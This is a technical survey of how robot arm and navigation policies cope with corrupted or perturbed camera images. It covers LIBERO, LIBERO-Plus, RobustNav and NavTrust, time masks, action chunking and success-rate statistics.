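# Robustness of robot policies to perturbed camera images, and how manipulation benchmarks measure it

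## How a robot policy uses camera images, and how a perturbation is defined

Robotic manipulation is the use of robot arms to grasp, move and place objects. Many arms now run on a learned policy, a function that maps what the robot observes to its next actions. Much of what the robot observes comes from cameras, and the images can be disrupted when a worker's hand covers the lens, a lamp fails, a loose cable drops frames, or somebody puts a printed pattern in view to mislead the policy. To measure how robust a policy is to such problems, researchers alter the images on purpose, run the policy on them, and count how often it still completes the task. They do most of this work in simulation, where they can rerun a task from the same starting position as often as they like.

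Most of the policies belong to two families. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a pretrained vision-language model and maps images and a written instruction to robot actions. A world-action model (WAM) also learns to predict future images or states, and uses these predictions to help choose actions. Both kinds of policy run in a loop, repeatedly taking in new camera images and outputting actions.

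### The control loop

OpenVLA-OFT is a useful example because many robustness tests include it. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, derived it from OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters. Each call to the policy with a new observation is a query. At every query, the full version of OpenVLA-OFT receives an instruction, an image from a fixed scene camera that views the workspace, an image from a wrist camera mounted near the gripper, and proprioception, meaning the robot's own readings of its joints, gripper and hand position. An encoder turns each image into 256 vectors, the robot state adds one more, and the network processes all of them together with the words of the instruction.

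The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. On the simulated arm, each action is seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it and one for the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT returns eight actions at a time, and Kim and colleagues execute all eight before querying it again. The arm takes 20 control steps a second, so each pair of images determines 8/20 = 0.4 seconds of motion. The policy cannot respond to changes in the scene during that time until the next query.

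The original OpenVLA needed about 0.24 seconds to compute a single action, while the redesigned network computes a chunk of eight in about 0.07 seconds. Success also rose by 14 percentage points on average, with the largest gains on long tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that chunks help because they reduce compounding errors. However, chunks also make the robot slower to react. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, describe part of this problem as "stale-action exposure", the number of queued actions that a robot still executes after its surroundings have changed and before it receives a new image.

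Many policies execute only part of each chunk. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which the policy predicts a chunk of H actions and the robot executes the first E. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests two VLAs this way. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 predicts ten actions and the robot executes five, which takes a quarter of a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 predicts 40 and the robot executes eight. In *FAVR* (2026), the policy predicts 50 actions, and the arm executes ten of them on one benchmark and all 50 on another. How long the robot acts on one image therefore depends partly on the test settings, which can differ between two studies of the same model.

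Some controllers keep the unused actions and average them with newer predictions for the same moment. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) describes a setting in which nearly every control step has predictions from seven or eight overlapping chunks. With this averaging, one bad image still influences the arm after the policy has processed newer images, but it has less weight at any one step.

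### The time mask

Let o(t) be the true camera image at control step t, and let T be some transformation of images, such as a blur. A perturbation replaces the true image whenever a time mask m(t) equals 1:

- if m(t) = 0, the policy receives o(t);
- if m(t) = 1, the policy receives T(o(t)).

The perturbation leaves the instruction, the proprioception and the physical scene unchanged. Reinforcement-learning researchers had formalised this separation between observation and true state before VLAs existed. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), the agent chooses its action from a perturbed observation, while the environment transitions from the true state. Moving a cup mid-task is not a perturbation under this definition, because it changes the scene and the image still shows the scene accurately. When there are two cameras, each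 has its own mask, and Suh and colleagues alter one view while leaving the other clean.

A blackout replaces the feed with black frames and fits the formula directly. A freeze keeps repeating one old frame, so the formula needs a small extension in which T must return the image from the moment the fault began instead of the current one.

The shape of the mask distinguishes cases that are all called "noise". For example, an episode, which is one attempt at a task from reset to success or the step limit, might last 220 steps. The policy receives a query every 8 steps, starting at step 0, for a total of 28 queries.

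| Pattern | Steps at which m(t) = 1 | Altered queries out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Present from the start | 0–219 | 28 |
| Begins mid-task and stays | 100–219 | 15 |
| Burst of one second | 100–119 | 2 |
| Burst of a quarter-second | 105–109 | 0 |
| Intermittent | 0–15, 56–71, 112–127, 168–183 | 8 |

The perturbations in the first two rows are persistent, meaning they last from onset to the end of the episode. The others are transient, meaning they end, or come and go, within the episode. The last row follows a schedule from Jiang, who corrupts a run of consecutive queries out of every seven. Here the run is two queries long.

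The quarter-second burst falls between the queries at steps 104 and 112, so the policy never receives an altered image. If a burst lasts d steps and starts at a random moment, and the policy is queried every h steps, the chance that the burst overlaps a query is d/h when d is smaller than h. For this burst, the chance is 5/8. A single altered frame that lands on a query determines eight steps of motion. Policies that take in several recent images at once are exposed for longer. Readers need the query interval to interpret a burst length given in seconds.

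### Content, strength, onset and duration

Content is what the transformation does to the image. It may be a noise corruption, such as blur or random pixel noise, which is not optimised against the policy. It may also be an adversarial perturbation, which an attacker optimises to make the policy fail. Strength is how much the transformation changes the image. Lee and colleagues apply blurs and fog at a numbered severity level. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the size of an adversarial patch at 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. A blackout has no adjustable strength. The error from a freeze grows as the robot moves, because the frozen frame is accurate only at first.

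Onset is when in the episode the perturbation begins, and duration is how long it lasts. Researchers measure onset from different events. Suh and colleagues start some faults at reset and others shortly after the gripper closes. They count the gripper as closed once the gap between its fingers has stayed below two centimetres for three steps. Zhang and colleagues trigger their changes when the hand first comes near a designated object. If the hand never gets there, the episode contains no change but still counts towards the success rate. Wu and colleagues define onset as the first moment when the patch measurably shifts the predicted actions, which can be later than the first patched frame.

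Onset and duration are easy to confuse because a later onset also shortens the perturbation in persistent tests. In the table above, moving the onset from step 0 to step 100 cuts the duration from 220 steps to 120. It also gives the robot 100 clean steps in which to complete part of the task. If the success rate is higher with the later onset, the cause might be the timing, the shorter duration or the head start. Holding the duration fixed while moving the onset removes the difference in duration, but the head start remains.

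The labels in the literature do not correspond exactly to masks either. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) divides its tests into static shifts, whose parameters or fault rules are fixed from before the first action, and runtime interventions, which a trigger introduces during execution. A camera that drops every third frame from reset onwards would count as static because its fault rule is fixed, but not as persistent, because its mask switches between 0 and 1 throughout.

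### Why a wrong action outlasts a bad image

If a test corrupts one in ten of the photographs it gives to an image classifier, accuracy can fall by at most ten percentage points, because a wrong answer on one photograph doesn't affect the answers on the others. Corrupting three of the 28 queries in a robot's episode affects about the same share of its input, but it can make the whole episode fail.

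A robot policy runs in a closed loop with its environment. Let s(t) be the physical state at time t, meaning the positions of the arm and the objects. The next state s(t+1) depends on s(t) and on the action, and the next image shows s(t+1). An altered image changes the action, which changes the state shown in every later image, even if the camera captures those images correctly.

In an invented but plausible example, a hand moving at ten centimetres a second covers four centimetres in one eight-step chunk. If a corrupted image turns the direction of travel by 30 degrees, the hand ends up about two centimetres from where it should be. The next image is clean, but it shows the gripper beside the cup instead of over it. The wrist camera has moved with the hand, so its view has shifted too.

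Whether the policy can recover from there depends largely on what it learned. Policies of this kind usually learn by imitating demonstrations, and skilled demonstrators seldom end up two centimetres beside the cup. Wu and colleagues stress that a defence that removes a perturbation does not put the robot back where it would otherwise have been. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) found a similar effect after locking one of the arm's joints for a set number of steps, releasing it, and letting the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task. Like a camera fault, a locked joint can hinder recovery by leaving the robot in a state far from the familiar path.

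Feedback can also repair damage, since the policy can correct its course at every query. Policies differ a good deal in how well they do this. On a real two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues watched the VLA π0 try again after it failed to grasp a toy-sized green pepper. Another VLA, RDT-1B, missed the bowl and kept pouring the ingredients into empty space, perhaps because it relied more on proprioception than on its cameras. π0 might recover from a short burst of bad images that could make RDT-1B fail the episode.

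For this reason, per-image measurements are a poor guide to task failure. Lee and colleagues compared action predictions at 1,000 moments when a corruption had just begun. The prediction from the corrupted image was about twice as far from the clean-image prediction as the unused remainder of the previous chunk was (1.294 against 0.643 in their distance measure). The plan therefore does change abruptly when the corruption begins, but measuring how many tasks fail as a result requires running complete episodes.

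### LIBERO

Most of those episodes take place in LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark with a Franka Emika Panda arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the arm. Robustness researchers mostly use it more simply, to test a policy on the same tasks it learned from the demonstrations.

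Four LIBERO suites, each with ten tasks, are relevant here. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but it must identify the correct one of two identical bowls by its position. LIBERO-Object asks for a different object in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and varies what the robot must do with them. LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10, consists of longer tasks. Policies typically receive images from a scene camera and a wrist camera, and some also receive proprioception. The released π0.5 version for LIBERO does not use proprioception, as Suh and colleagues point out, so it has less other information to rely on when a camera fails.

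The simulator judges success by checking logical conditions. For the instruction to open a cabinet's top drawer and put the bowl in it, the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside. The episode ends when both conditions hold or the robot reaches a step limit. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) uses limits of 220, 280, 300 and 520 steps for Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, which is 11 to 26 seconds of motion at 20 steps a second. Success doesn't depend on how the robot meets the conditions, so an arm that knocks over a neighbouring box on the way can still succeed.

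Current policies score nearly 100% on LIBERO, the standard test, where OpenVLA-OFT already averaged 97.1% in 2025. This helps perturbation studies, because if a policy almost never fails on clean images, there is little doubt that the alterations caused its failures on altered ones. But high scores don't show how much a policy relies on its cameras. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that some high-scoring policies carried out the usual grasp after the target object had been removed, and reached for its usual place after it had been moved. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not present this as proof of memorisation. Still, a policy that partly replays a familiar motion needs its cameras less, so it could withstand a camera fault in LIBERO by repeating that motion, which would not help it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

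### Success rates, drops and sampling error

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark that holds each image change for the whole episode, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat this rate as an estimate of the probability of success given a certain perturbation. The absolute drop is the clean success rate minus the perturbed one, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the clean rate.

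Absolute and relative drops in success rate can rank policies in opposite orders, because a policy with a low starting rate has fewer points to lose. When Zhang and colleagues changed the scene or the camera view mid-task, SmolVLA fell from 26.1% to 15.0% and MolmoAct2 fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. SmolVLA lost fewer points (about 11 against 13) but a larger share of its original success rate (about 42% against 17%).

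Zhang and colleagues ran every case both with and without the change, so they could also count how many individual outcomes reversed in each direction, which the net drop does not show. With the change, MolmoAct2 failed 1,336 cases that it had solved without it, or 20.8% of its original successes, and solved 264 that it had originally failed.

Every such success rate is measured over a limited number of episodes. In tests on a real WidowX arm, Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, and the arm succeeded in nine of ten trials. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, puts the underlying success rate between 60% and 98% with 95% confidence. When they froze the same camera instead, the arm succeeded in five of ten trials (interval 24% to 76%). The two intervals overlap, and by Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance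 about 14% of the time if the underlying rates were equal. Even zero successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

Simulation brings the margin down, though only with the square root of the number of episodes:

| Episodes | Where the number occurs | 95% margin near 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Real-robot trials per condition, Suh and colleagues | ±26 points |
| 150 | One LIBERO suite, ten tasks from 15 starting states, Suh and colleagues | ±8 points |
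| 500 | One LIBERO suite, ten tasks with 50 episodes each, *FAVR* | ±4.4 points |
| 2,000 | All four suites, *FAVR* | ±2.2 points |
| 8,000 | All cases, Zhang and colleagues | ±1.1 points |

The margin of error shrinks as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. At 95% success, 150 episodes leave a margin of about 3.5 points either way. The margin is larger for a drop in success, because both the clean and perturbed rates carry error. With two independent sets of 150 episodes and success rates near 50%, the difference is uncertain by about 11 points either way. At that sample size, a five-point gap between two kinds of blur is weak evidence that their effects differ, but sampling error would not explain a 40-point drop. Starting the clean and perturbed runs from identical states usually narrows the margin, since easy and hard starting positions then affect both rates equally.

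These calculations also treat episodes as independent, but 15 attempts at the same task are not independent. Suh and colleagues account for this in some comparisons by resampling whole tasks instead of single episodes. For one 36-point difference in how often the robot dropped its object, this gives an interval of plus or minus 12 points, compared with about nine if the episodes were independent. None of these intervals includes variation between training runs. Suh and colleagues trained each of their main simulation policies once, and a policy trained again in the same way might respond differently to the same fault.

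## Corrupted images in robot navigation: RobustNav and NavTrust

Robotics researchers borrowed from image classification the practice of corrupting images at fixed strengths. RobustNav (2021) and NavTrust (2026) apply it to robots that navigate buildings. Most of their corruptions last for the whole episode, but NavTrust also includes a camera that cuts in and out.

### ImageNet-C and severity levels

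*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, because thick fog can hide an object that is still visible through thin fog. ImageNet-C therefore has 75 versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the benchmark would measure how well a classifier handles corruptions absent from its training data.

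Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier on one corruption by adding up its error rates over the five levels and dividing by the total for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's error on this measure. Most of this apparent gain in robustness came from better ordinary accuracy, since ResNet-50's error on clean photographs was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that the corruptions caused, ResNet-50 averaged 105% of AlexNet's.

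They also built ImageNet-P, an early time-varying test made up of sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames. As the picture gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. The frames were fixed in advance, so errors could not accumulate.

### RobustNav's tasks and corruptions

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tests the corruptions in a closed loop. It trains navigation policies by reinforcement learning in 60 simulated apartment scenes with clean images, then tests them in 15 unfamiliar scenes with corrupted images. At each step, the policy receives one new image and chooses one action, such as moving forward 25 centimetres or turning 30 degrees. It has at most 300 steps and must choose an "end" action to signal that it has arrived.

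In PointNav, the robot must reach given coordinates and stop within 20 centimetres of them. A simulated GPS and compass give its position relative to the goal throughout. In ObjectNav, the robot has no GPS or compass and must find an object of a named type, such as a television, then stop within a metre of it with the object in view. Each task has about 1,100 test episodes. The policies come in versions with and without a depth camera, which measures the distance to surfaces.

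RobustNav includes seven visual corruptions. Five have severity levels from 1 to 5: motion blur, defocus blur, low lighting, speckle noise (grain that is stronger in bright areas) and spatter (dirt or droplets on the lens). The other two, a cracked lens and a field of view cut from 79 to 39.5 degrees, have no severity levels.

Four further corruptions change how the robot moves and leave the images alone. A constant bias makes every step too long or too short, a random bias varies the error from step to step, and drift pulls forward motion to one side. A motor failure leaves the robot unable to turn in one direction, either left or right. The motor failure cut PointNav success from 98.8% to 20.6%, while the other three corruptions left it above 92%.

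### Success weighted by path length

Success rate treats a direct route and a long detour alike. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length (SPL) to separate them. For each episode, let S be 1 for success and 0 for failure, l the length of the shortest route, and p the distance that the robot actually travelled. The episode scores

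S × l / max(p, l),

and SPL is the average over all episodes.

Suppose the shortest route is four metres in each of four episodes. The robot succeeds in the first three, travelling four, five and eight metres, and fails in the last. The scores are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. SPL is the average of these scores, 0.575, while the success rate is 75%.

Motion blur in RobustNav shows why the extra measure is useful. It lowered the camera-only PointNav policy's success rate by about three points but its SPL by almost ten (83.1% to 73.4%). The robot reached its goal almost as often, but by longer routes. However, *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) both point out that SPL does not penalise turning on the spot, so a robot can stop and look around without lowering its score.

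### What RobustNav found

For corruptions with severity levels, the success rates below are for severity 5. The second column gives ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The navigation policies use the same network to process their camera images.

| Corruption | Classification accuracy | PointNav, camera only | PointNav, camera and clean depth | ObjectNav, camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
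| None | 69.8% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% |
| Low lighting | 35.8% | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% |
| Motion blur | 10.1% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% |
| Cracked lens | 57.7% | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% |
| Defocus blur | 9.4% | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| Speckle noise | 7.8% | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Narrow field of view | 45.4% | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% |
| Spatter | 19.7% | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% |

Classification accuracy on corrupted images is a poor predictor of navigation performance. Motion blur nearly destroys object recognition but barely affects PointNav. Spatter reduces classification accuracy less than either type of blur does, yet it harms PointNav the most. The effect depends as much on the task as on the corruption. In PointNav, the robot always knows where the goal is and needs the camera mainly to avoid obstacles. In ObjectNav, it has to recognise the target, and the same motion blur reduces its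 success rate by about two-thirds.

Severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions either. In repeated runs of the camera-only PointNav policy, success under defocus blur was 94.6% at level 3 and 75.8% at level 5. Under spatter, it was already down to 38.4% at level 3 and fell only four more points by level 5. A claim that a policy "withstands severity 3" is therefore of little use unless it names the corruption.

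Image corruptions can do much more harm together than separately. In the supplement to *RobustNav* (2021), a cracked lens alone lowered the success rate by about 17 percentage points and motion blur alone by about three, but together they lowered it by 73, to 26%. Tests that apply one corruption at a time would not reveal this effect.

Corrupted images also reduced success more on longer routes. With clean images, the camera-only policy reached at least 98% of PointNav goals at every distance. With spatter, it reached 75% of goals within about 2.3 metres but only 10% of goals more than 4.4 metres away. Longer routes expose the robot to more corrupted frames, but they also have more obstacles, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer exposure.

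Chattopadhyay and colleagues also looked at how the robots failed. Defocus blur raised the average number of blocked moves, mostly collisions, from 2.6 to 14.6 per PointNav episode, but the robot still succeeded in three out of four episodes. In ObjectNav, the robots often declared success in the wrong place. When the simulator ended the episode as soon as the goal was in range, the success rate rose by seven percentage points with clean images and 14 with defocus blur.

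The depth camera gave strong protection only because its readings were clean. Realistic depth noise cut PointNav success to 85.3% even with uncorrupted colour images, and adding speckle noise cut it further to 75.1%.

### What training and adaptation recovered

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy on the camera-only PointNav policy. Data augmentation alters the training images with random crops, shifts and colour changes, none of which copies a test corruption. Self-supervised adaptation keeps training the policy's visual network after deployment, on a side task that needs no human labels. The network learns to predict either which action the robot took between two images or, in the other version, how far the software has rotated an image.

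| Treatment | Clean | Narrow view | Defocus blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 42.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33.6% |
| Data augmentation | 98.5% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 88.4% | 23.9% |
| Adaptation by predicting actions | 37.3% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 57.9% | 14.2% |
| Adaptation by predicting rotations | 94.6% | 50.6% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| Further training with rewards on the test corruption | – | 72.9% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 91.8% |

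Augmentation helped most with the narrow view, probably because random crops resemble it, but reduced performance under spatter. Predicting rotations nearly doubled success under spatter but lowered it by over 20 points with the cracked lens. Predicting actions reduced performance in every condition, including on clean images. The last row is a rough upper limit, since a deployed robot would not normally receive rewards for reaching its goals. Its results suggest that the corrupted images still contained most of the information the policy needed.

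Adaptation also takes far too long to help with a brief fault, such as a cable that drops frames for two seconds. The robot had about 166,000 steps in the corrupted scenes to adapt, which *RobustNav* equates to at most 2.4 days on a real robot. That might be acceptable for a permanently scratched lens.

### NavTrust

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer systems. ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid follow written directions through a building, and WMNav, L3MVN, PSL and VLFM search for a named object. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL use only colour images, while the other four also use depth.

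NavTrust has eight image corruptions: motion blur, low lighting with and without sensor noise, spatter, lens flare, defocus, a black disc in the centre of the image ("foreign object"), and blackout. Each has a strength between 0 and 1 instead of five levels, and Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.5 or 0.6 depending on the dataset. They also corrupt depth readings and written instructions.

Defocus, flare and spatter lowered success rates by only six or seven points on average. Blackout lowered them much more for the colour-only systems, by 22 points for NaVid, 25 for Uni-NaVid and 27 for PSL. Among the systems with depth, ETPNav lost 15 points and L3MVN lost none. Low lighting with noise affected some systems even more than blackout, with losses of about 29 points for NaVid and 31 for PSL.

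To compare systems with different clean success rates, Jiang and colleagues divide each system's success rate under each corruption by its clean success rate and average the results, so a score of 1 means no loss. VLFM had the best score on corrupted colour images, 0.94, against 0.64 for Uni-NaVid and 0.62 for NaVid. But random noise in VLFM's depth readings reduced its success rate from 50% to zero. This suggests that VLFM resisted corrupted images at least partly because it relied on another sensor, as in RobustNav.

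Jiang and colleagues tested remedies for sensor corruption on ETPNav only. One remedy was to train on corrupted images, either drawing a new corruption for every frame or keeping one type for a whole episode. Whole-episode training gave the better average on image corruptions (0.92 against 0.89), and they suggest this is because steady corruption disturbs ETPNav's map-building less. Frame-by-frame training did better on blackout (58% success against 52%) but much worse on motion blur (52% against 66%). A policy may plausibly cope best with the time pattern it trained on, but the evidence is thin, since frame-by-frame training also did slightly better on flare and noisy low light.

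Distillation, in which a policy trained on corrupted data guides a second one, scored 0.93 on images and 0.85 on depth. Adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network, raised the depth score from 0.62 to 0.89 but left the image score at 0.33, apparently because they did not suit ETPNav's image network. *FlowDec* (2026) instead restores the images and leaves the navigation policy unchanged.

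Jiang and colleagues also ran two of the systems on a real robot in a laboratory. Both needed 25 steps with clean inputs. Under blackout, Uni-NaVid failed, while ETPNav arrived in 52 steps, or 46 after training on corrupted data. The step counts come from a single laboratory, so they illustrate the simulated trend but don't measure its size.

### When each corruption applies

| Corruption | Timing |
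|---|---|
| RobustNav: both blurs, low lighting, speckle noise, spatter | Every frame, at one severity |
| RobustNav: cracked lens, narrow view | Every frame, with a fixed crack for each scene |
| RobustNav: constant motion bias, drift | Drawn once, then the whole episode |
| RobustNav: random motion bias | New draw at every step |
| RobustNav: motor failure | Whole episode |
| NavTrust: all image corruptions except blackout | Every frame |
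| NavTrust: blackout | Random frames, with a fixed probability |

The time mask m(t) is 1 from reset to the end of the episode for every visual corruption except blackout. For blackout, m(t) is 1 with some probability p at each frame. If the draws are independent, a run of black frames lasts 1/(1 − p) frames on average. Even at an illustrative p = 0.5, the average is two frames, and only one run in 512 would reach ten. NavTrust therefore tests a flickering camera and provides little evidence about one that goes black and stays black, which later experiments on robot arms examine.

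The draws also don't depend on what the robot is doing, so a black frame is as likely in an empty corridor as at a doorway. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) uses a more regular disturbance, swinging the camera 40 degrees left and right at consecutive steps, but this doesn't depend on the robot's activity either. Neither test can show whether a disturbance is more dangerous at some moments than at others.

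A brief camera fault can also affect a policy after it ends if the policy stores past images. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) blurred part of this stored history for two navigation models. Blurring half of it lowered success from 56.0% to 50.0% for CorrectNav and from 48.5% to 44.0% for DualVLN. Blurring 90% lowered success to 35.8% and 21.6%, respectively. The rates are consistent with a test set of 134 episodes, which is too few to be sure of the smaller drops, but the larger ones suggest that corrupted frames in the history can still reduce success after the camera has recovered.

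### What carries over to robot arms

Several of these lessons apply to manipulation. Image-recognition scores cannot replace tests over complete episodes, and a policy that handles a corrupted sensor badly can still perform well if a second sensor is clean. For an arm, that second sensor might be a wrist camera or proprioception. Manipulation tests can also use graded corruptions, and LIBERO-Plus applies sensor noise of this kind to robot arms.

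Mistakes can have different consequences in navigation and manipulation. In RobustNav, a robot could bump into furniture a dozen times and still succeed, because a blocked move did little more than waste a step. A mobile robot that briefly loses its view can often stop, or turn and look again, though this helps less with a lasting fault such as a dirty lens. A robot arm may be holding a full cup or pressing a drawer shut when the image disappears. Stopping can be safe there too, but one wrong movement may spill or drop something, and restoring the image won't undo that.

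The arm may also make more movements based on each image. RobustNav's policies choose one action per frame, whereas OpenVLA-OFT executes eight. But an arm in LIBERO never has to recognise that it has finished, because the simulator does so. Errors in recognising the end of the task were one of the main problems that corrupted images caused in ObjectNav.

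## Noise held through the whole episode: LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues released LIBERO-Plus in October 2025 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It tests robot arms much as RobustNav tested mobile robots. Each variant of a task changes one thing, such as the lighting or the sharpness of the camera image, for the whole episode.

Two earlier suites automated this kind of test. The COLOSSEUM (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) and VLATest (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generate variants of simulated manipulation tasks with different lighting, camera positions and object arrangements. The COLOSSEUM also changes background textures, and VLATest rewords the instructions. According to the comparison by Fei and colleagues, neither suite includes image noise or grades its variants by difficulty.

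### Building and grading the variants

LIBERO-Plus starts from the 40 tasks in LIBERO's Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites and changes them along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | The scene camera moves up to twice as far away, moves 15–75° around the scene, or turns 2–10° in place | 1,599 |
| Robot start | The arm's joint angles at reset | 1,550 |
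| Instruction | A language model rewrites the wording | 1,537 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room and work surface | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | Blur or fog in the scene-camera image | 1,601 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a target in a different position | 1,525 |

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidates, 500 for each combination of suite and dimension. They ran several existing policies on the candidates, removed those that all or most policies solved, and balanced the rest across subtypes, which left 10,030. Because this procedure deliberately removes easy cases, a LIBERO-Plus score does not estimate how often a policy would succeed under typical blur or lighting.

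The difficulty levels also come from policies' results. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast (a version of π0 that compresses its actions into fewer tokens) and UniVLA on every variant. Level 1 contains the variants that all four solved, Level 2 those that three solved, and so on to Level 5, which none solved. The levels therefore reflect what was hard for these four policies in 2025. By definition, the four score 100% at Level 1 and 0% at Level 5, so only other policies' results can show whether the levels generalise.

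### The noise operations

The five operations that LIBERO-Plus calls sensor noise are four blurs and fog. None of them is the random grain that the term usually suggests. All except Gaussian blur are also among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. The weakest and strongest settings below come from the appendix to LIBERO-Plus, and Lee and colleagues list the intermediate ones.

| Operation | Settings | Weakest | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Strongest |
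|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Radius and spread σ, in pixels | 5, 2 | 10, 4 | 15, 6 | 35, 20 |
| Gaussian blur | Spread σ, in pixels | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Zoom blur | Maximum magnification (step) | 1.11 (0.01) | 1.20 (0.02) | 1.30 (0.03) | 1.56 (0.03) |
| Fog | Density, decay rate | 0.5, 3.0 | 1.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.0 | 5.0, 1.3 |
| Glass blur | Spread σ, pixel displacement, repetitions | 0.5, 1, 3 | 0.9, 2, 3 | 1.1, 3, 2 | 2.5, 5, 1 |

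Motion blur smears the image along a line at a random angle between −45° and 45°. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. At σ = 10, a bright dot spreads over roughly 40 pixels, enough to merge a small object with whatever is next to it. Zoom blur averages copies of the image at increasing magnifications, so the centre stays fairly sharp while the edges streak outwards. At the strongest setting, a point 50 pixels from the centre smears across 28 pixels. Glass blur combines a mild blur with small shifts of individual pixels, as if the image were taken through textured glass. Fog brightens the image and lowers its contrast.

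The severity numbers are easy to confuse with the difficulty levels. Severity refers to the settings in the table and goes up to at least 9, while difficulty runs from 1 to 5 and depends on which policies succeeded. A mild blur can therefore be rated Level 5 if the task is hard.

Lee and colleagues point out that the noise affects only the scene camera, so the time mask m(t) is 1 at every step for that camera and 0 at every step for the wrist camera. According to integration notes from RoboVerse, a robot-simulation platform, the software applies the noise after rendering and draws its random details from an unseeded generator. The corrupted pixels may therefore differ between runs even though the physics is identical.

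### How ten policies coped

Fei and colleagues first ran ten policies on the unfiltered candidates. The table gives success rates, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

| Policy | Cameras | Clean | Noise | Viewpoint change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Scene and wrist | 94.2% | 79.4% (−14.8) | 15.8% (−78.4) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Scene and wrist | 97.1% | 76.7% (−20.4) | 59.7% (−37.4) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | Scene and wrist | 97.6% | 76.3% (−21.3) | 57.9% (−39.7) |
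| π0-fast | Scene and wrist | 85.5% | 75.8% (−9.7) | 66.4% (−19.1) |
| RIPT-VLA | Scene and wrist | 97.5% | 73.8% (−23.7) | 58.3% (−39.2) |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | Scene | 95.3% | 51.4% (−43.9) | 16.8% (−78.5) |
| UniVLA | Scene | 95.2% | 25.3% (−69.9) | 4.3% (−90.9) |
| OpenVLA | Scene | 76.5% | 19.3% (−57.2) | 1.1% (−75.4) |
| Nora | Scene | 87.9% | 17.6% (−70.3) | 4.0% (−83.9) |
| WorldVLA | Scene | 79.1% | 12.2% (−66.9) | 0.3% (−78.8) |

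A policy's success rate on clean images poorly predicts its success rate on noisy ones. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by two percentage points on clean images and by more than 50 on noisy ones. The number of cameras a policy uses is a much better predictor. Every policy with a wrist camera succeeds more than 70% of the time under noise, because LIBERO-Plus doesn't add noise to that camera's images.

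The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the versions of OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera. Removing the wrist camera lowers the success rate by less than two points on clean images but by 25 points under noise. The wrist camera still leaves a large difference unexplained, since OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeds about twice as often under noise as UniVLA and more than twice as often as the other policies that use only the scene camera. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-fast. Varied robot data isn't enough by itself, though, because OpenVLA and Nora also learned from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from many robots, and they are among the worst under noise. OpenVLA-OFT also differs from OpenVLA in predicting eight actions at a time as continuous values, and nobody has tested how much that contributes to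 its robustness.

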